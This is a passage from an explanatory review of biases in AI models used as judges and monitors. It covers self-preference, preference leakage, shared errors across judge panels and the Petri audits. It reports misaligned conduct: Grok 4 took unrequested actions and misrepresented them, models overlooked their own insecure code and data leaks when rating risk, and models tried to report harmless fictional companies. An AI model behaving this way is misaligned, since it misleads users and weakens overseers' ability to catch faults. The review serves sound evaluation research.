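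Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer familiar wording. They compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers (1,852 of 1,960) but only 42% of the votes for another model's (118 of 278). They measure bias as the difference, 0.52. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

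Mistaken votes could produce much of that 0.52. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If 7% of all votes were random mistakes, more than half of the votes against GPT-4 would be wrong, and a perfect judge would also score about 0.52. That error rate is plausible because the human judges in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 81% of verdicts without ties, about the rate expected if each erred 10% of the time.

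Wataoka and colleagues tested their explanation using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and the difference was about the same whether the judge or another model had written the answer. The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because they could not obtain perplexities from it.

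### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separated bias from quality by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of a more neutral panel. In their model, judge A picks its own answer over B's with probability σ(*δ* + *b*), where *δ* is the true gap in quality, *b* is the judge's bias, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(*δ*). The DBG score (short for the difference between the biased and the gold judge) is the average gap between the two:

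DBG = (how often A picks its own answer) − (how often the gold judges pick A's answer)

Suppose one judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 comparisons and the gold judges pick that answer in 64. The judge's DBG score is 6 points. A second judge picks its own answer in 85 of 100 comparisons and the gold judges pick it in 86. Its score is −1, so it shows no bias toward its own answers, even though it picks them more often than the first judge does.

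The gold judgment was a majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs of answers, it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time. The two sets of judgments gave the stronger model similar win rates, 66% and 63%, because their disagreements mostly cancelled out.

These judges all compared their own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct:

| Judge | DBG score, in points |
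|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, and that models trained to reason before answering (the last two in the table) are not necessarily less biased than others. Only the first conclusion rests on large differences. Each score comes from 500 questions. If a judge and the gold panel disagree on a quarter of them, a DBG score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so most scores in the table are compatible with zero.

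Style accounts for part of the effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting may also have improved weak answers, which would lower the score of a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad.

Training data also affect self-preference. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same 200,000 conversations, after which their self-preference scores were 2.1 and 1.1. Meta's and Alibaba's own versions, which were trained separately, scored 6.1 and 7.6. The researchers suggest that shared data make the models' answers and judgments more alike. That reduces self-preference but need not make either model a better judge, because two models that learn the same mistaken standard will tend to score each other's answers about as highly as their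 own.

### Poor judgment can look like self-preference

A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time. If that answer deserved to win only 8% of the time, the judge would have a DBG score of 42 points without any favouritism, which is almost exactly the score of the smallest Qwen model.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the self-preference of strong models was justified, because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mostly on questions the judge had answered badly, where its judgment is also least reliable.

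Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced it with an equally losing answer from a third model. The self-preference that remains is

Δ = *P*(judge picks its own losing answer) − *P*(judge picks another model's losing answer)

If a judge picks its own losing answers 40% of the time and other models' losing answers 36% of the time (also invented numbers), the 4-point difference is self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this control.

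When the researchers reused Chen and colleagues' data, the ranking by size changed. The smallest Qwen model picked its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, close to chance, and its remaining self-preference was −0.2 points. The 32B model picked its own losing answers only 22.3% of the time, but its remaining self-preference was 11.9 points. Large models may thus be better judges overall and still have more true self-preference. On Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, however, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own losing summary than another model's.

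If a judge accepts a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself, and would accept that mistake from any model, this control subtracts the error as poor judgment. Subtracting it is correct when measuring self-preference, but the error still affects an audit's results.

### Blind scores and false labels

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) removed writing style as a factor by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each received 200 sentences describing possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story, and chose the 20 most useful. Each model did this 30 times. The choices were still distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

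The same ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing who had chosen them. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best. In a statistical model that adjusted for how strict each judge was and how good each model's sets were, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

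That estimate leaves out two judges that gave almost every set the same few scores. With them included, the estimate was 0.18 and clearly above zero. A further analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. It showed no clear self-preference on average, but the effect varied widely, with a spread of about half a point. Some judges may therefore have favoured their own sets while others marked theirs down.

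In a second experiment, the researchers told the judges who had supposedly made each choice. For each judge, they formed 40 pairs, each made up of one of its own sets and a set by another model to which it had given nearly the same blind scores. (Each model had made only 30 sets, so some sets were in more than one pair.) The judge then scored both sets in each pair under two labels, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model". Averaged over the four qualities, the scores were:

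| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own sets | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Other models' sets | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved scores by about 0.43 points. The true author made no difference, which was largely to be expected because the sets had been matched on the judge's own scores. All ten judges scored sets higher when they were labelled as the judge's own than when they carried the other label. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the sets labelled as their own and lowered the others. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the only reliable change was higher scores for sets labelled as their own, and for GPT-5.5 it was lower scores for the others.

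The effect also appeared, though it was smaller, when the models judged research proposals on a ten-point scale. Proposals labelled as the judge's own scored 0.20 points higher overall and 0.24 higher for novelty, but 0.12 lower for feasibility. Since feasibility scores fell, the label seems to change what the judge expects to find in a proposal, not just raise its scores.

### How both results can be right

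Chen and colleagues found self-preference in blind comparisons where judges read full answers, including their tone, format and detail. Making the style uniform reduced the bias. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on average, but their judges saw only sets of identical sentences, so style could not influence them.

Size may also be part of the explanation, because the largest DBG scores came from small models that judged poorly, while Chae and colleagues used large, recent ones. But Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found strong self-preference in recent models when the judges read written answers. Eight models answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. The measure is

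rank bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the answer's own author)

On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7. Without the scoring criteria, the average bias was almost the same, at 1.26 places.

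Rankings and scores can give opposite impressions of whether a judge favors its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It generally scored strictly, so an auditor who looked only at its scores would have thought it underrated its own answers.

No doctor has yet checked these rankings, so Sol's ranking of its own answers could be correct and the other seven judges' rankings wrong. Even if Sol's ranking is wrong, it may not be favouring its answers because they are its own. A model whose standard for a good medical answer includes citing guidelines and listing exceptions will write answers like that, then rank them highly because they meet that standard. This was less likely in the story task, because the models chose sentences for usefulness and then scored the sets on other qualities.

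The two 2026 studies also labeled answers differently. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues used the label "your own", which is unambiguous, whereas a model may fail to identify its own product name.

### When the judge trained the model it grades

A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the larger model, or a related one, favours the student when grading it.

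GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, and had the three large models judge the students against one another. If WR(*i*, *j*) is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, the excess for student *i* is

excess(*i*) = (WR(*i*, *i*) − *m*) / *m*, where *m* = ½ [WR(*i*, *i*) + WR(*i*, *j*)]

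The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If each judge gave its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gave that student 40%, then *m* would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

| Pair of judges | Students based on Mistral 7B | Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

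The last row could mean that neither judge favoured its student. But the score measures only how far the two judges differ, so the row would look the same if they shared a preference, such as one for the style that Llama's student had learned.

The other tests used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. Leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the models that had written the training data, and to 2.8% when they were more distant relatives. Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the judge's model, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. It was only 5.2% for students that learned from the large model's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying its answers.

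The judges favored their own students' answers without being able to identify them. When asked which answers came from their own student, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. A small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of which student wrote them. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%.

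Hiding model names from the judge offers little protection here, because the student has its own name and the judge doesn't recognise it anyway. An auditor could avoid judges related to the student, but developers rarely publish where their training data came from.

### Leniency about a model's own mistakes

For a safety test, the worrying form of self-preference is a judge that overlooks its own failures. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this on tasks where a program could settle whether an output met each criterion. They considered only criteria that an output had failed, and calculated

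ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On 5,685 tests of code, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but a disproportionate share of its errors were on its own code. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were close to 1.

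A model that misunderstands a task writes faulty code, and if it still misunderstands the task when it judges the code, it will mark the code as correct even when the author's identity is hidden. This is a simpler explanation for part of the result than leniency, though GPT-5 may also have been lenient with its own code.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated the role of authorship by keeping the output fixed. A model wrote code or took an action, then rated it for correctness or risk. In one condition, it saw the output in a new conversation, as something a user had submitted. In the others, it rated the output in the same reply or later in the same conversation, where the output appeared as its own earlier work.

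When the model rated code in a fresh conversation, the probability that a working piece of code got a higher rating than a faulty one was 0.99. This probability fell to 0.92 when the model rated its work later in the same conversation, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. Ratings of faulty code rose the most. In one setting with harmful instructions planted in the files, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting insecure code when it was presented as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

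When a different model rated the same code in the same conversational format, the figure stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' outputs would therefore miss the problem.

Khullar and colleagues found that merely telling the model it had written the code typically changed its risk ratings by less than 0.5 points out of 10, much less than the conversation itself did. This small effect, under 5% of the scale, doesn't conflict with the results of Chae and colleagues, whose label effect of 0.43 points was about 7% of their scale's range, and whose effect on research proposals was about 2%.

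### What blinding cannot remove

An auditor can easily remedy some of these biases by leaving out any statement of who wrote an answer and putting the answer in a fresh conversation. Having the judge score the same answers twice, labeled once as its own and once as another author's, shows how much the label affects the scores. Having a model rewrite all the answers in one style removes some of the remaining clues to who wrote them, but adds traces of the rewriting model's own style.

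What these steps leave untouched is the judge's idea of a good answer. Suppose that the score judge *j* gives to answer *r* is a sum of four parts:

*S*ⱼ(*r*) = *Q*(*r*) + *c*(*r*) + *p*ⱼ(*r*) + *l*ⱼ

*Q* is what the answer deserves, *c* is an error that all the models share, *p* is the judge's individual taste, and *l* is the effect of the label. Blinding sets *l* to zero. Subtracting another judge's blind score for the same answer removes *Q*, as intended, but it also removes *c*:

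*S*ⱼ(*r*) − *S*ₖ(*r*) = *p*ⱼ(*r*) − *p*ₖ(*r*)

The rank bias, the leakage score and the DBG score all depend on this kind of comparison, so none of them can detect an error that all the judges share. For example, every judge might equate sycophancy with gushing praise and give a calmly sycophantic answer 3 out of 10 when it deserves 8. The measured self-preference would then be zero even though every score was 5 points too low. The human votes used by Wataoka and colleagues and the code tests used by Pombal and colleagues could expose such an error, because neither came from a model.

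The judges may share a bias toward longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, a larger effect than self-preference. Longer medical answers may really be better, but finding out would require doctors' ratings, which the study lacks.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares ratings from language-model judges with ratings from people. The judges' ratings of how verbose an answer was correlated with its length at 0.87, while people's correlated at only 0.44, so people evidently meant more by "verbose" than length. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also agreed with the model's description of itself in a way that people's ratings of the same samples did not. Without the human ratings, a researcher could have taken that agreement as evidence that the test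 was valid.

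## Judge panels drawn from several developers

A test's designers can replace a judge made by the target's developer, or use several judges so that one judge's quirks count for only part of the score. Whether either change removes the circularity depends on how often models from different developers make the same mistakes and on whether the judges all work from the same description of what to look for.

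### Petri's two auditors and three judges

Anthropic released Petri, a broader auditing tool than Bloom, in October 2025 and later combined the two. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore. A generator model, called the auditor, writes the target's instructions, then plays the user and simulates any tools, much as in Bloom's rollout stage. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for many traits, such as deception and sycophancy.

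For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Anthropic called the results very provisional and warned that using current AI systems as auditors "imposes some fundamental limits" on such tests.

The second version of Petri, described in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), used models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran one conversation from each of 181 seeds, which gave 362 conversations per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored every conversation, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 got the best results overall.

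Those two models come from the developers that supplied both auditors and two of the three judges, and Claude Opus 4.5 was itself a judge. The two models may simply have behaved best. But Anthropic reports averages over the three judges, so readers can't tell whether each judge scored its own developer's models more leniently.

Averaging over a panel also doesn't remove such a bias. Suppose each judge scores its own developer's models 0.06 points too favourably on Petri's scale from 0 to 1. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then each gain 0.02 points, and models from other developers gain nothing. Averaging makes the bias smaller and spreads it evenly across the three developers on the panel, but models from other developers are still at a disadvantage. Anthropic could check for this without running anything new, by averaging only the scores from judges that don't share a developer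 with the target.

Anthropic singles out Grok 4, an outside model from xAI, for deceiving users. Bias is an unlikely explanation because the researchers also examined the transcripts and found that Grok repeatedly took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when questioned. A reader can check that finding against the record of Grok's actions without relying on any judge's idea of deception.

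Reading transcripts also showed that an average score can be misleading even when every judge scores the conversations correctly. Anthropic had made the scenarios more realistic by rewriting the seeds and adding a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Claude models then said less often that they were being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Several targets also took less drastic action on their own initiative, which looked like better behaviour. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that some targets had probably just missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among mundane material.

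### What a nonprofit can change

Anthropic says the 2026 transfer of Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs will help keep the tool independent of any AI lab, so that people inside and outside the industry see its results as neutral and credible.

A developer that maintains a test of its own models has a conflict of interest, because the maintainer decides which situations the test includes, which behaviours count as bad and which faults to fix first. The developer could favour itself without meaning to, for instance by looking harder for flaws in the test when its own model does badly. Meridian Labs avoids this conflict because it has no model in the rankings. It develops Petri with a team from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has used the tool to study whether models sabotage AI research.

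The transfer did not in itself change the test. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' current documentation, describes a tool based on Anthropic's original work, with more than 170 ready-made seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. Claude models serve as both auditor and judge in its example audit for sycophancy, as they do in the Petri Bloom example. Users can choose other models or write their own dimensions, but many will probably start from the example. An organisation with no ties to Anthropic could therefore run an audit in which one Anthropic model creates the evidence and another interprets it.

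Institutional independence lets new people revise the definitions, but if they keep the existing definition of sycophancy, any gap in it will remain.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

How much a panel helps depends on the correlation between its judges' errors. Suppose each of *k* judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at *ρ*. The variance of the panel's average error is

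σ² [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*]

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging three judges' scores cuts the error variance by two thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three judges cuts it by one third, and averaging a hundred cuts it by only about half. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that every judge makes on every conversation, such as missing unenthusiastic flattery, and running more conversations would only narrow the error bars around the wrong value.

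Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much more two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For multiple-choice questions with *m* options, and models that are right on fractions *a*₁ and *a*₂ of them,

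chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

For example, suppose two models give the same answer to 75% of a set of ten-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 64.4% and *κ* is 0.30. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 37.8% and *κ* is 0.60, because accuracy explains much less of their agreement.

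The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, uses the probability a model gives each option instead of only its top choice. Two models that split 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 between two options count as nearly alike, although their top choices differ. But using probabilities also mixes similarity with confidence. Two identical models that always give the correct one of two options a 60% probability have a CAPA of 0, because their observed and chance agreement are both 52%. If better models are more confident, CAPA could rise without their mistakes becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures of similarity, so confidence is unlikely to explain all of their results.

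### Judges favour models that resemble them

Leaderboards that use a model as judge often leave that model out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough to prevent bias. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test covering 14 subjects, in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

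As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% of the time, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model). Judges also gave higher scores to similar models from outside their own family. The correlation between a judge's scores and the models' similarity to it averaged 0.84.

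Accuracy accounts for part of that correlation, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges. It was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B and generally higher for small judges.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. Without an answer key, though, the judges may only have accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, rather than favoured similar models. Roytburg and colleagues' control addressed this problem. Shared mistakes would be more serious for a panel than favouritism, because a judge from another developer may make the same ones.

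### Do mistakes become more alike as models improve?

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so question difficulty does not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, the kind used as judges.

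Mistakes in the answer keys could account for some of the rise. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they produce about a quarter of the apparent errors of a model that scores 80%, but only about a twelfth of those of a model that scores 40%. Two strong models that both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key would be counted as sharing a mistake.

A second large study, summarised in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), found a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models again had more correlated errors.

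Both studies used mostly multiple-choice questions and tested models older than those on Petri's panel, so they don't establish how similarly Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge a conversation.

Petri's first tests found a possible shared mistake in open-ended behaviour. Models sometimes tried to report a fictional company even when its supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that familiar stories influenced the models more than a wish to prevent harm did. Judges that learned from the same stories might also see misconduct in these harmless cases.

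### Replacing the model that wrote the test

Substitution experiments offer more encouraging evidence. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for turning scientific papers into briefs for policymakers. In one of its 18 tasks, a model reads a claim and decides whether a paper supports or contradicts it. OpenAI's o3 wrote ten labelled claims for each of 85 papers. Experts reviewed all 850 claims and corrected three.

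Since OpenAI's GPT-4o was among the models being tested, the researchers worried that it might have an advantage. They had DeepSeek-R1 write a second set of claims and tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on both:

| Model tested | Claims written by o3 | Claims written by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.0 | 89.0 |

DeepSeek-V3 came first both times, so o3's claims did not put OpenAI's model first. Wu and colleagues conclude that the concern does not affect their benchmark, but these figures don't support a conclusion that strong. DeepSeek's lead grew from 0.4 to 2.1 points when a related model wrote the test. If the reported uncertainties are independent, that 1.7-point increase has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it could be chance or a family advantage of several points. The o3 claims were also so easy that both models scored close to 100, which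 left little room for a difference between them.

The drop of 10 to 12 points is much clearer than any change in the gap. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to DeepSeek-R1 writing harder claims, although wrong labels would also lower both scores. Either way, a reader who saw only GPT-4o's score could conclude that it makes about one error in 70 or one in 8, depending on who wrote the test. Safety audits often need to estimate how frequently a model does something harmful, and an unchanged ranking doesn't provide that estimate.

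In a second substitution, Wu and colleagues replaced o3 with MiniMax-M2, from another Chinese developer, in two writing tasks. Every score changed by less than one point. But o3 had written the reference text for only 20 of the 85 papers in those tasks, and experts had written the rest, so the substitution was unlikely to change the scores much.

Changing the judge had a larger effect. When models described a study's methods for policymakers, their average scores out of 100 were:

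| Model tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | MiniMax-M2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 62.5 |
| Mistral Large | 64.1 | 61.6 |

The two judges, Gemini and MiniMax, ranked the models in the same order, but the gap between first and last was 26 points with Gemini and 4 with MiniMax. The choice of model therefore seems to matter a great deal going by Gemini's scores, but hardly at all going by MiniMax's.

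### Test questions taken from documents

*DoGMaTiQ* presents a case where using a model in both the test and the tested systems did distort a ranking. The method grades long reports by how many questions from a checklist they answer. A model writes the checklist from source documents, so each answer is based on text that no tested system wrote. The researchers used these checklists to rank 59 report-writing systems and compared the result with a ranking based on human-written questions. The rank correlation was 0.899 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, but only 0.465 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them.

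Ten of the 59 systems had used Llama to predict which questions a good report should answer, and then wrote their reports around those questions. When Llama also wrote the checklist, these systems got highly inflated scores because the questions it had predicted tended to match those on the checklist.

The researchers credit two defences, taking questions from documents and using a different model family. Taking questions from documents was not enough by itself, because Llama's questions also came from the documents and a manual check found them well grounded. Using a different model family works only while the tested systems don't use that family. The researchers expect that Claude's checklist would have inflated the scores of the same ten systems if they had run on Claude.

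Claude may also have been better at writing questions, which would account for part of the gap. The gap nearly disappeared when the comparison was with a ranking for which people had both written the questions and graded the reports. The rankings from Claude's and Llama's checklists correlated with that ranking at 0.664 and 0.653, respectively. Llama's checklist was still worse at ordering the best systems, which is usually what people care about in a ranking.

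### A second reviewer, and a better one

Song tested directly whether a reviewer from another developer finds different mistakes. The material was 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, according to the experiment's logs. Each contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in fresh conversations, and so did three models from OpenAI and Google. All the reviewers in this table received the same instructions:

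| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

None of the outside reviewers was clearly better than Claude on a measure that combines the two columns, but pairs of reviews differed more. In the main comparison, two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

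Different blind spots are one possible reason, but GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. It is therefore fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. Song could do this for 145 errors, of which the mixed pair found 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

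Both models in the mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, missed the same 65 errors. If their misses were independent, they would have shared about 54, so their misses correlate at about 0.31. Some of that correlation may arise because certain errors are hard for any reviewer to catch. Whatever the cause, someone relying on the pair would still be unaware of 43% of the errors.

Outside reviewers also make mistakes. Song classified 9.4% of their unmatched reports as products of the reviewer's training, mostly claims that some feature or tool did not exist. Claude had presumably learned about tools that the other models had not. A judge on a mixed panel could mark a correct answer wrong for the same reason.

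There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. All the material was in Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the main comparison in English. A program identified the errors each review had found, partly by matching keywords against Korean text, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Song also had only transcribed records of the Claude reviews, not the raw outputs. Across other pairings of the same reviews, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30% and 43%.

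*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites Song for the finding that a reviewer's capability matters as much as its independence. Song concludes only that the results are consistent with capability mattering more. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, because each outside reviewer differed from Claude in both capability and independence. Separating them would require equally capable reviewers from the same developer and from different ones.

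### Grading AI-written papers a second time

Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide a more recent example of how changing the judge can affect results. They studied a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote research papers on 15 open scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the integrity of each paper, for example by checking whether its description of the method matched the code. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. Two of the agents ran on OpenAI's models, four on Anthropic's and three on open-weight models, so Astra was judging agents that ran on its own developer's models alongside competing agents.

 

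Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rubric. Astra had passed 6 of the 30, and Opus passed 12. The two models gave the same verdict on 22 papers. Opus passed 7 that Astra had failed, and failed 1 that Astra had passed.

When either judge graded a paper more than once, it gave the same verdict on at least 93% of the criteria. The two judges agreed with each other 82% of the time. Repeating the grading with Astra alone would have made the pass rate look far more certain than it was.

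The judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order by the average share of integrity criteria that they failed:

| Agents' models | Failed according to Astra | Failed according to Opus | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 |
| Open-weight | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 |

Opus was more lenient than Astra towards every group, and the gap in percentage points was largest for Anthropic's agents. This is consistent with self-preference, but the differences between groups could be due to chance, and they depend on the measure. Astra found a failure rate of only 3.5% for OpenAI's agents, so Opus's rate could be at most 3.5 points lower. In proportional terms, Opus was most lenient towards OpenAI's agents, finding 63% fewer failures than Astra, compared with 51% fewer for Anthropic's agents and 13% fewer for the open-weight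 group.

The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain some of their disagreements. Nobody has yet determined which judge was right on the 438 criteria where they differed. Averaging their pass rates would give a figure between the two, but it would not necessarily be closer to the truth.

The two judges also used the same rubric, which may have a gap that neither could reveal. Only two or three criteria per paper check whether reported numbers match the agent's files, so a judge looks mainly at headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to trace every number to the result it describes. It traced only 14% of the numbers for the agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 63% for one of OpenAI's agents, although Astra had given the two agents similar integrity scores. The program misses many numbers that do have a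 source, and the researchers treat this contrast as a hypothesis. If they are right, a third judge using the same rubric would probably overlook the same numbers.

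## Checking judges against people, program outcomes and null cases

When two judges disagree about a transcript, a third judge's vote doesn't show which is right, but other kinds of evidence might. If the target had to do something on a computer, the computer's records can show whether it did. A researcher can also build test items whose correct verdict is known in advance, or have people read the transcripts. Any of this evidence could show that all the judges are wrong, which adding more judges cannot do.

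### What the database recorded

tau2-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent, a language model with tools, talks to a customer played by another model. It looks things up in an airline's or a shop's database and may change the records if the company's written policy allows it. Each task comes with an annotation of how the database should look at the end, so a program can score the result without reading the conversation. Companies that serve real customers usually have no such annotation, and rely on a judge model that reads the transcripts.

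Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether these two kinds of scoring are interchangeable. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, produced 2,160 conversations, and four evaluators scored each one:

| Evaluator | What it could see |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | The expected and actual final database, and the required actions |
| Judge | The transcript and the log of tool calls |
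| Judge with policy | The same, plus the company's policy |
| Write check | Whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether one occurred |

The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which also simulated the customer. It judged each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

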